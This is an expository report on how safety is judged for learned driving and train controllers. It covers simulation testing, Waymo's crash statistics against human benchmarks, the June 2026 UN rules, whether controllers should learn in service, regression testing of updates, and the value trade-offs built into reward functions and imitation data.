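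### What simulation adds

A test car on the road spends nearly all its time in situations that any competent controller can handle, but a simulator can be set to run just the dangerous ones. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once every 100,000 miles. A test fleet would have to drive a billion miles to meet 10,000 such cases, whereas a simulator can run them in days. If the controller crashes in two of the 10,000, the estimated risk from cut-ins is two crashes per billion miles.

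If cut-ins happen twice as often as assumed, the risk is twice as high as estimated. The estimate also depends on simulated drivers reacting as real ones do, and it leaves out any danger that nobody put in the simulator.

*TeraSim* (2025) simulates ordinary traffic so that dangerous encounters arise without being chosen in advance. Its developers tested the planner from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, in about 6,000 runs. They estimated one crash every 240 miles, compared with one every 540,000 miles for an average human driver. A rate that high could come from a poor planner, unrealistic traffic or both. The simulator also gave the planner the exact position of everything, so the test did not cover mistakes in perception.

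Deaths are too rare to count on the road, so Waymo has used simulation to study them. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. Because people had caused these crashes, the simulation could not reveal new kinds that only a learned controller would cause.

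### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. It compares its crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
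| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo takes the data on its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA, and the data on human drivers' crashes from police records. It counts every crash its cars were in, regardless of fault. The last row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. The count of 3 could rise, because Waymo counts an injury as serious only when a police report confirms it, and it has not obtained every report.

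The human figures need two adjustments. About 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to allow for them. Without this step, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy central streets have more crashes per mile than suburbs.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read company reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent qualified, partly because the companies had to report even light contact. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Per mile, they had 68 per cent fewer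 than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

The two studies agree closely on injuries, but they share some crashes and use very different benchmarks. For human drivers in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains some of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards central streets. Comparing Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 with the lower benchmark would cut the reduction from 90 to 47 per cent. That comparison would be unfair to Waymo, because its rate includes minor injuries that people don't report to the police, but it shows how much the result depends on the benchmark.

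Both studies leave out freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports both the company's safety record and California's decision to call Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and bar them from freeways. The record and the decision are compatible because data from city streets do not show how the cars handle a closed freeway lane.

### Choosing whom to compare with

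A human-driven car always has someone in it, but a robotaxi is often empty on its way to a passenger. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across several companies, using only crashes severe enough to compare. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless cars' crashes and 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap.

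Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as crashes in which someone was injured. This is a good answer to the criticism that its cars only appear to crash less. Having fewer people in cars also means fewer get hurt, which is a real benefit, but Teoh and colleagues point out that it could disappear if robotaxis add traffic.

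A comparison with all human drivers includes people in old cars without automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92 per cent lower than those for the whole driving population, and 90 per cent lower than those for the newest cars. The technology in newer cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

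The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If impaired and distracted people drove a tenth of the miles and had 40 per cent of the injury crashes, the other drivers would have two-thirds of the average rate, or about 2.5 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be 73 per cent lower than that. The share of miles is a guess, but it would have to be very wrong to eliminate the difference.

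Researchers can also go wrong by comparing crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes robotaxis look about 1.7 times as dangerous as they are.

For most other companies, no crash rate exists. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Jang instead compares the mix of crashes. Among driverless cars, a smaller share of crashes involved one vehicle turning across another's path, or a single vehicle on its own. But a company's cars could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often.

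The reports come from the companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had hit something else. When Jang had a language model read the companies' written accounts, its output matched the damage records in only seven of those crashes. Jang therefore used the damage records to decide who hit whom. The IIHS researchers relied on the written accounts, so they may have missed some crashes in which the robotaxi hit something else.

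### What an average can hide

Waymo's overall reduction combines very different results:

| Type of injury crash | Predicted by the human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end collisions have fallen by only about half, and they now make up roughly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the earlier IIHS data, the other driver hit the Waymo car in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Waymo's cyclist crash rate in that study was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but with only three such crashes, the true figure could have been anywhere from about a third to nearly four times the human rate. The 271 million miles now available make the improvement for cyclists much clearer.

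Waymo's mileage is still too low to show whether its cars are more dangerous than human drivers to smaller groups, such as wheelchair users. If wheelchair users make up 1 per cent of the pedestrians in the benchmark, human drivers would have injured about one of them over the same mileage, and a fleet three times as dangerous to them would have injured about three. But a fleet that was only as dangerous as human drivers would still injure three or more by chance about 8 per cent of the time, so three injuries would not prove that the fleet was more dangerous.

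The record also combines many versions of the software. Suppose Waymo replaces its software every eight weeks, so that each version covers 32 million miles. A version as deadly as human drivers would have about a 70 per cent chance of completing those eight weeks without a death. Waymo has now driven close to 275 million miles in total, but the formula assumes that the controller stays the same throughout. The company says it has not driven enough to compare deaths separately, so it groups them with serious injuries.

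Injury crashes are frequent enough to reveal a release that makes them much more common. Waymo's fleet usually has between two and three a week, and if a new version doubled that rate, the company could be fairly sure of the increase within about a month. But a fleet can also have a very good crash record while its cars repeatedly do something dangerous. Crash counts would not have revealed that the August 2025 release led cars to pass stopped school buses, because Waymo knew of no resulting collisions.

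Waymo uses tests and a safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough to release. It uses these statistics only later, to check those tests and the safety case.

### Four meanings of "safe enough"

British safety law requires employers to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a second sensor on a railway's trains would cost £10 million and prevent three deaths. British transport planners value each prevented death at about £2 million, so the benefit is about £6 million. The railway would probably still have to fit the sensor, because £10 million is not grossly disproportionate to £6 million. A company can almost always take another precaution with a learned controller by collecting more data and training it again, so it has to show why it stopped where it did.

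French railways developed a different rule, that a new system must be overall at least as good as the one it replaces. This sets a much higher standard for a train than for a car. Roughly 40,000 people a year die on American roads, so a driverless car has a low standard to meet. A learned train controller replaces a trained driver whose mistakes the signalling already catches, so it could be far safer than any car and still not satisfy the rule.

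In 2017 a German government ethics commission said that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human drivers cause, which it called a positive balance of risks. Suppose total traffic deaths in a city fall from 100 to 60 a year, but cyclist deaths rise from 10 to 15. The balance is positive, but a cyclist could fairly ask why she should carry more risk so that people in cars carry less. To prevent this, a regulator has to set limits for each group as well as for the total.

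Those two rules compare a new system with what it replaces, including drunk drivers. Others want a higher standard. Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects in its title that the human standard is too low, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating human drivers does not by itself make a vehicle safe. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state safety officials, thinks people have held driverless cars to too high a standard. According to its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, people have expected these cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

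The "competent and careful human driver" standard is stricter than average human driving but does not require perfection. It is attractive because machines must meet the standard the law already sets for people, and companies get no credit for doing better than drunk drivers. It is now the central benchmark in international rules.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, approved two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the main duties. A manufacturer must:

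- run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life
- present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- support it with simulation, track tests and road trials, and show that the simulations are credible
- monitor the vehicles in service, report on how they perform, and fit equipment that records safety data

The system must also be at least as safe as a competent human driver. None of these duties specifies a number of test miles or a permitted death rate. The manufacturer has to argue that its evidence is sufficient, and the authorities have to judge that argument. The effectiveness of these duties therefore depends heavily on whether the authorities examine the argument more carefully than QinetiQ examined the one for the Nimrod's safety.

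The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the cars sold in the United States, objected to the benchmark while the GTR was still a draft. In comments to NHTSA, it called the benchmark "a comparative standard that cannot currently be quantified". The draft did not define the human driver or explain how a company would show that its system was equivalent. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they need requirements they can measure. The Alliance also opposed stating that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because sensors can be blocked and braking takes distance. It supported adopting the GTR but asked for measurable tests in set scenarios.

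The objection is right about driving as a whole, since nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers, but it is weaker for single situations. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, includes a model driver who starts braking 0.75 seconds after becoming aware of the danger from a car cutting in. A simulator can compare a controller with that driver thousands of times. But such comparisons mostly test reactions, and careful drivers also avoid trouble in advance, for example by slowing down outside a school before any child appears. A list of set scenarios also leaves out every situation that nobody thought of, whereas a manufacturer writing a safety case must at least discuss the possibility of such situations.

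Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected start date within about a month of the vote. But a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls the regulation a draft and gives the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

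The GTR falls under a separate treaty, to which the United States is a party. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. The June vote therefore imposed no duty on carmakers in the United States.

### The case for deploying early

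In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many lives would be saved by allowing driverless cars on the road once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, rather than waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Across hundreds of modelled futures, allowing them early nearly always saved more lives, in some cases more than half a million over several decades.

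A simplified version shows why. Suppose 40,000 people die each year and driverless cars cover a fifth of all miles. Cars that are 10 per cent safer would save 800 lives a year, or 8,000 over ten years. Those lives would be lost under the stricter policy of waiting for a better car. Deploying early may also help developers improve the cars sooner, because the fleet meets more unusual situations.

Nobody could confirm beforehand that the cars were 10 per cent safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, this would take 51 billion miles of test driving, or about 245 years at Waymo's current pace. A regulator who meant to admit cars that were 10 per cent safer could easily admit some that were 10 per cent more dangerous, which would cause 800 more deaths a year instead of preventing 800.

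Early crashes could also delay the safer cars that would follow. In the same example, cars that are 75 per cent safer would save 6,000 lives a year. If public anger over early deaths delayed them by 16 months, the delay would cancel out all the lives saved in the first ten years. The worry is realistic. Teoh and colleagues observe that two crashes, Uber's in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes.

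Waymo's record weakens both objections for the streets where it has driven, because an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes is so large that the figure could be far too high and there would still be fewer crashes. The record does not help a company that is just starting or one that does not publish its mileage. Waymo's early passengers had to rely mainly on the company's tests, because the record did not yet exist.

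### People who never agreed to take part

Testing a controller on public roads exposes pedestrians and cyclists to an uncertain risk that they can avoid only by staying at home. Robotaxi passengers choose to ride, but Elaine Herzberg did not choose to take part in a test, and neither did the nine-year-old who suffered minor injuries when struck by a Waymo car in a school zone. The NTSB is investigating the Waymo crash. In medical research, doctors normally need a person's informed consent before testing a new treatment on them.

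Defenders of testing answer that nobody consents to human drivers either. Newly licensed teenagers drive alone, even though they crash more often than experienced drivers. Waiting also puts people at risk without their consent, because some will die in crashes that a better controller would have avoided. Nobody can identify those people in advance, which makes their deaths easier to overlook but no less important.

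The comparison with new drivers is only partly convincing. Most people who face the risk from young drivers were once young drivers, or have relatives who are, so they benefit from letting new drivers learn on public roads. A company that tests on public streets keeps the profits and much of the knowledge, while people who may never ride in its cars bear part of the risk. A new driver's mistakes are also limited to one car, while a learned controller's can recur across a whole fleet.

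It is impossible to ask every pedestrian for consent, so public authorities have to consent for them. Similarly, an ethics board can approve trials of some emergency treatments on unconscious patients. The board normally requires that the treatment offer those patients a prospect of benefit, and an independent committee can stop the trial if the results are bad. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo expand in San Francisco. The decision was lawful, but city officials, the authority closest to the people on the street, had objected that the cars were getting in the way of firefighters. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian less than two months later.

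An authority's consent to a trial on other people's behalf means little if the authority cannot see the results. NHTSA cannot calculate a crash rate for most companies because it does not have their mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring every company to report its miles by month and location, and separately for driverless and supervised driving. This would take very little effort, since companies already know how far their cars have driven. A regulator could then notice when a fleet had a higher crash rate than the drivers it was replacing, and stop the trial.

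## Should a controller go on learning after it enters service?

Test results and crash records apply to the version of a controller that produced them. A frozen model keeps the same weights in service, so its results and records still apply to the version on the road. A company can also retrain the model centrally on data from the whole fleet and send the new version to every vehicle. With in-service learning, each vehicle changes its own model as it operates.

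Companies that use learned controllers in transport today, such as Waymo, generally freeze the model between updates and retrain it centrally. According to a United Nations paper on AI in vehicle safety systems, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, "learning does not occur as incremental training in the field".

Programmed controllers have adjusted themselves in small ways for decades. A car's engine computer, for example, uses an exhaust sensor to correct the fuel supply, and stores the correction for the next journey. Engineers wrote the rule for changing that one number and limited how far it can change. A neural network that learns in service can change thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody knows what most of them stand for.

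### The case for learning on board

Central retraining is slow. *Communications of the ACM* gives the example of a system that must quickly recognise a new model of car, but retraining it can take days or weeks. Brakes and tyres also wear at different rates on different vehicles, so a model trained on fleet averages may suit none of them perfectly.

A frozen model can deal with some of this if it has the right inputs. For example, engineers could give the train's braking network a fifth input, the deceleration that full braking achieved at recent stops. If pad wear reduces this deceleration from 0.7 to 0.6 m/s², the braking distance from 40 m/s grows from 1,143 to 1,333 m. The network can then command earlier braking without any change to its weights, and the engineers can test it over the whole range of wear before it enters service.

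That only works for changes that somebody foresaw. In 1989 an engine failure on United Airlines flight 232 destroyed all the hydraulic systems of a DC-10, and with them the normal flight controls. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. A software update could not have reached them in time, and a damaged aircraft can't stop and wait for help as a damaged car can.

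### NASA's F-15 tests

In the 2000s NASA tested whether a neural network could learn to control a damaged aircraft in flight. It used a modified F-15 fighter with canards, small extra wings near the nose. The control system included a written model of how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick. The network compared the real response with this ideal, added a correction to the commands, and kept changing its weights to reduce the difference.

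The engineers simulated damage in software, so the pilot could cancel the simulation and return to the conventional controls. They also limited the network's corrections to keep a sudden bad one from jolting the aircraft.

In one test, researchers froze one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, which made the aircraft roll when the pilot tried to pitch. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, a task that needs precise control. NASA's John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the pitch response. But the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections come slightly too late and make each swing worse.

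In another test, the engineers changed how the canards moved to make the aircraft less stable in pitch. Adaptation increased the margin of stability and brought the response closer to the ideal. However, the network's weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring, and Bosworth concluded that this needed more work.

The tests showed that in-service learning can help with sudden damage, at least on a research aircraft with a professional test pilot ready to switch the learning off. They did not show that such learning would be safe on an airliner, where the damage would be real and the pilots could not cancel it.

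Programmed adaptation has failed too. On 15 November 1967 an X-15 rocket plane broke apart in a dive, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its control system followed a rule, written by engineers, for adjusting how strongly it responded to the aircraft's movements. After Adams came out of a spin at nearly five times the speed of sound, the system began to oscillate and did not reduce its response enough to stop the oscillation. Engineers could study the written rule afterwards to see why. With the F-15's network, they would also have needed a record of how its weights had changed during the flight.

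### When every vehicle is different

A controller that changes itself soon differs from the version the regulator approved. A frozen model is easy to check, because a computer can calculate a short fingerprint from its weights and compare it with the approved version's. Krid (2021), presenting the views of the motoring federation FIA, asks for a way to test throughout a car's life whether valid AI software is installed. If the model learns in service, its fingerprint changes at the first adjustment, and the mismatch doesn't show whether the car has become better or worse.

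Crash statistics also become much less useful. Waymo's 3,000 cars drive about four million miles a week, or about 69,000 miles a year each. By the formula in the previous section, it takes 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that a controller injures people less often than American drivers did in 2013. A single car would need 56 years to drive that far, and its controller would have changed many times by then.

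One advantage of having many versions is that 3,000 cars that have learned separately are less likely to make the same mistake on the same day. But they all use the same training procedure, so a flaw in it could still affect every car.

A vehicle can also learn the wrong behaviour from experience. If a car learns from its owner's interventions, an owner who presses the accelerator at every amber light will teach it to drive through them, and the car will get no evidence of the mistake until it meets oncoming traffic. A car that learned only from its own outcomes could learn to do the same, since driving through an amber light nearly always saves time and very rarely causes a crash.

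People could deliberately mislead a controller that goes on learning in service. If pedestrians found that stepping towards a robotaxi made it stop, they could do so repeatedly until it learned to stop for anyone near the kerb, or to ignore them. Central retraining is vulnerable too. During a UN discussion of *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper by the parts suppliers' and carmakers' associations (CLEPA and OICA), the carmakers' representative called "poisoned data" a major issue. But a company can inspect centrally collected data before training on them and test the retrained controller before any car uses it.

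A safety envelope reduces these dangers. The proof for the Simplex train did not involve the network's weights, so it still holds if the network goes on learning. But the envelope would not stop the network from learning to ignore people on the track. The network might also learn to use the backup as its normal brake, for example if its reward function favours punctuality and does not penalise emergency stops.

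### Forgetting

A neural network can lose an old skill while it learns a new one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In a thesis on continual learning, Cossu explains that ordinary training does not keep a network stable enough to retain what it has learned.

Two weights are enough to show why. Suppose that a very simple brake controller calculates

brake command = a × s + w × r

where s is 1 when the train has to slow down, and r is 1 on wet rails and 0 on dry ones. The correct command is 0.5 on dry rails, and 0.3 on wet rails so that the wheels don't slide. The controller has trained only on dry rails, which gave it a = 0.5 and w = 0. It therefore commands 0.5 on wet rails too, which is 0.2 too much.

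Now it enters service in a rainy month and learns only from wet rails. Training changes each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. Both contributed equally, so each falls by 0.1:

| | a | w | Command on wet rails (correct: 0.3) | Command on dry rails (correct: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After learning from wet rails only | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
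| After learning from both | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The controller now brakes correctly in the wet but too weakly in the dry. If full braking gives 0.7 m/s² and the train holds this command from 40 m/s, it needs 2,857 m to stop on dry rails instead of 2,286 m. The month's data would not show the problem, because the rails were never dry.

The last row shows that the controller was able to hold both skills. If training alternates between wet and dry examples, the remaining error halves in each round and soon disappears. A company that retrains centrally can do this because it has kept the old examples. A vehicle that learns on board has to store a selection of them, or use a method that protects the weights its old skills depend on. Cossu notes that researchers have mostly tested such methods on a narrow task, recognising new classes of objects, so the tests are weak evidence that the methods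 would work for a controller that has to brake.

### What regulators allow

Aviation regulators are starting with models that don't learn in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation, and will initially approve only learned AI. EASA began with supervised learning carried out before the system enters service. Its proposed third concept paper includes reinforcement learning, but that doesn't mean a controller may learn in flight, because a developer can do all the trial and error in a simulator and then freeze the result.

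The new UN rules for road vehicles are similar. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) write that UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 are based on the assumption that vehicles will not learn online in a way that changes their driving in real time, and also call this a prohibition. An assumption leaves more room for argument than a ban, since a manufacturer might say that adjusting the steering for worn tyres isn't a change in driving behaviour.

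Carmakers show little sign of wanting to use that room. When a UN working party discussed FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' representative agreed that any new version of AI software that affects a vehicle's approval needs its own approval before deployment. In the 2023 discussion, France's expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, suggested considering a general ban on online learning in cars.

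For cars, it seems right at present to keep the controller fixed between updates. Learning in service would bring modest benefits, because adjustments for most wear and local conditions can wait a few weeks for an update, and it would undermine nearly all the evidence that regulators rely on. The argument for learning in service is stronger in aircraft, where a crew may have only minutes after severe damage. Even there, a fixed controller trained on many kinds of simulated damage might provide much of the benefit, and engineers could test it before it enters service.

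### How much to test again

As the brake-pad example showed, engineers have to retest all of a network's behaviour after retraining it. They have to test the whole vehicle even if they retrain only one component. Waymo's school-bus violations, for example, began after the company changed how its cars predicted other road users' movements.

A controller's overall test score is a poor guide to whether an update is safe. Suppose engineers run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 situations, and the old version fails in 200 and the new one in 150. The update may have corrected 110 of the old failures and introduced 60 new ones. Engineers call these new failures regressions and have to examine each one, because failing to detect one pedestrian matters much more than 60 slightly rough stops.

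To claim with 95 per cent confidence that an update makes the controller perform worse in fewer than one situation in 100,000, developers would need to test it in 300,000 representative situations and find no regression. A simulator can run that many before each release. Developers also add a test for every failure they discover on the road. These tests stop old faults from returning unnoticed but don't help with situations nobody has thought to include.

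UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to manage software updates through an audited process, and to seek approval again when an update affects an approved function. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), guidance from the UN vehicle forum WP.29, states that updates must not "significantly modify" certified functions without renewed certification. "Significantly" is hard to apply to a neural network, because the number of changed weights is almost useless for judging whether a change is significant. The test has to be how differently the vehicle behaves, particularly in dangerous situations.

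An update may also extend where a vehicle can drive, say from city streets to freeways. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft GTR was unclear about how manufacturers should manage such changes to the operational design domain after certification.

A vehicle's behaviour can change even when its controller's weights stay the same. The telecommunication union's expert warned in 2023 that new map data could make automated driving worse. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that in aviation, EASA expects an impact analysis if the onboard computer changes, because the earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over.

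The UN's working group on artificial intelligence is still compiling a list of these risks. Its *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists "process drift", and in its comments of June 2026 Canada proposed adding regression and catastrophic forgetting. The group plans to submit a formal version of the document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### One fault in every car

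Central retraining can give a whole fleet the same fault overnight. In October 2021 Tesla sent some customers a new version of its driver-assistance software. Within hours, drivers reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked for no reason. Tesla withdrew the release, sent out a corrected version within days and recalled 11,704 vehicles. It traced the fault to a communication breakdown between two chips, so this was an ordinary software failure rather than a learned one.

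Only a small part of Tesla's fleet had the release, which limited the damage. Companies can limit damage deliberately by releasing an update in stages. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 miles. If every car in a fleet the size of Waymo's installs it at once, there will be about 40 mistakes in the first week. If 1 per cent of the cars have it in the first week and 5 per cent in the second, the company can expect between two and three mistakes over the two weeks, with a 91 per cent chance of at least one.

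Somebody has to notice when a software release introduces a mistake. Waymo's school-bus fault came with a release dated 20 August 2025, the first known violation was on 22 September, and the last car got the correction on 17 November. None of the violations was known to have caused a crash, so a company watching only for crashes would have missed the fault. During a staged release, the company also has to look for changes in ordinary driving, such as how often its cars start moving beside a bus with flashing lights.

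A company should also be able to go back to the previous version quickly. This is simple with central updates, because the company still has the old weights and their test results, but it may not be enough if the old version has a known fault. Sandhu and colleagues report that the UN framework also requires vehicles to support remote termination, so that a company can take a dangerous version off the road. But switching off thousands of cars at once could block a city's streets, so the company would have to let them finish their journeys or reach a safe place first.

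### What to tell people

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's agreement. MCAS was fully programmed, and Boeing could have described it in a paragraph. When a company retrains a network, nobody may be able to describe the changes that way, because no person decided on most of them.

The company can still report what it measured. A driver who uses lane keeping every day gets used to its behaviour, and may brake too late if an update makes the car respond later to stopped traffic. Before the first journey after an update, the driver should be told of specific changes, such as that the car now brakes later or hands back control in heavy rain. A description like "improved driving performance" is too vague to help. Regulation No. 156 already requires manufacturers to make information available about an update's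 purpose and any changes to the vehicle's functions.

Robotaxi passengers can do little with such details while they ride, but they should be able to find out about a serious fault before they book. Fire crews and police need to know in advance if an update changes how the cars respond to hand signals or how to move a car that is blocking a street. Operators of aircraft and trains have to know early enough to retrain their staff.

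In-service learning makes this kind of notice almost impossible, since the behaviour may change during the journey.

Krid also argues that drivers should be able to refuse updates unrelated to safety, security or environmental performance. This is reasonable for a new screen layout, but harder to apply to a learned controller. Retraining a network to give a smoother ride may also change how well it detects cyclists, so the manufacturer can't honestly offer the smoother ride as a separate choice. Cyclists bear part of the risk if owners refuse a safety correction, so manufacturers have good reason to make these corrections compulsory, but they should then keep unrelated changes out of them wherever they can.

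## Who decides the value judgements inside a learned controller?

If retraining a car's controller gives passengers a smoother ride but makes the car slightly worse at detecting cyclists, somebody has traded cyclists' safety for passengers' comfort, perhaps without noticing. Every controller involves trade-offs like this. A metro train that brakes late keeps better time but throws standing passengers about, and a car that gives cyclists plenty of room delays the drivers behind it.

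In a programmed controller, the trade-off is usually a number or condition that somebody typed in, such as the braking rates used to calculate a safe following distance. In a learned controller, it depends on the choice of training examples, how people label them, and the reward function. Rail Engineer used the T-junction example from the 2018 seminar to ask whether the buyer of a driverless car should be able to set it anywhere between "caution" and "bold", when caution might mean waiting for hours and boldness might mean more crashes.

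### The price of a second

Suppose engineers train a car for this junction by trial and error in a simulator. The reward function takes off 100,000 points for a collision and k points for every second of delay. Waiting for a clear road takes 60 seconds on average, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. Pushing into a gap takes 5 seconds, with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The average losses are

waiting: 60k + 1

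pushing in: 5k + 10

| Penalty for delay | Loss from waiting | Loss from pushing in | What the car learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points per second | 7 | 10.5 | To wait |
| 0.2 points per second | 13 | 11 | To push in |
| 0.2 points per second, plus 3 points for making another driver brake | 13 | 14 | To wait |

Over 100,000 turns, pushing in causes nine extra collisions and saves about 1,500 hours of waiting, or roughly a week per extra collision. With a delay penalty of 0.1, a collision is as bad as 11.6 days of delay, so the time saved doesn't justify the collisions. Raising the penalty to 0.2 reduces that to 5.8 days, which makes pushing in worthwhile. The passengers get all the saved time, but drivers on the main road share the collisions with them. When some of the trouble to those drivers is counted, as in the last row of the table, the car goes back to waiting.

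A regulator can read the figure 0.2 as easily as a braking distance, but cannot tell from it that the car will push in, because that also depends on the simulator. If the simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, so that pushing in seems to cause a collision only once in 50,000 turns, the car will learn to push in even when the value placed on a second is 0.1. Nobody would have changed that value, and the engineers might believe they had built a cautious car.

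### What a network picks up from human drivers

A car that learns by imitation has no weight assigned to delay. If the drivers it copies crash once in 10,000 attempts at pushing in, 10,000 recordings of such attempts will contain about one crash, which the developers may well discard as bad driving. The remaining recordings would then show the time saved by pushing in but none of the damage it causes.

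A controller that imitates human drivers also copies their law-breaking. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a demonstration of the first version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software to drive by imitation. FSD is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. Musk said the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. Ashok Elluswamy, who was in the car with him, said only 0.5 per cent of people actually stop at them.

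If that figure is right, 10,000 recordings of drivers at stop signs contain 50 full stops. A network trained on all of them equally will learn to roll through stop signs. To make full stops half of the training material, engineers would have to count each of the 50 recordings 199 times. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. During the demonstration, the car still slowed at one sign but did not stop, and drove over the painted line.

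The car also began to move through a red light when the left-turn signal turned green, and Musk had to brake. His solution, quoted by VICE, was to "feed the network a bunch more video of traffic lights". Someone has to choose that video. Tesla says in *Article 39*, its published case for European approval, that the network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". If high quality means obeying the law to the letter, the company has to discard nearly all its stop-sign recordings, but if it means driving as sensible people do, the company has decided that some laws need not be obeyed.

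### Tesla's rolling stops, before and after

An earlier version of FSD also rolled through stop signs, but under a rule that engineers had written. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions for doing so. The driver had to have the function switched on. The car had to be approaching a junction where every road had a stop sign and none had a speed limit above 30 mph. It had to be travelling at less than 5.6 mph, with good visibility, and to have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

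Tesla drivers turned on rolling stops by choosing a driving style, which in effect let them choose a point on the seminar's scale from cautious to bold. According to The Drive, the "Average" and "Assertive" profiles both came with a notice that the car might perform rolling stops.

NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the function. Tesla then agreed to disable it and recalled 53,822 cars, though it knew of no crashes caused by the function. Musk wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). He and the regulator disagreed about whether the behaviour was acceptable, but both could see what it was, and a single software update removed it. A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because the software could still behave unsafely at junctions, including by not stopping completely, and did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). Engineers had written much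 of that version's driving logic too, so written rules had not ensured that the software obeyed traffic law.

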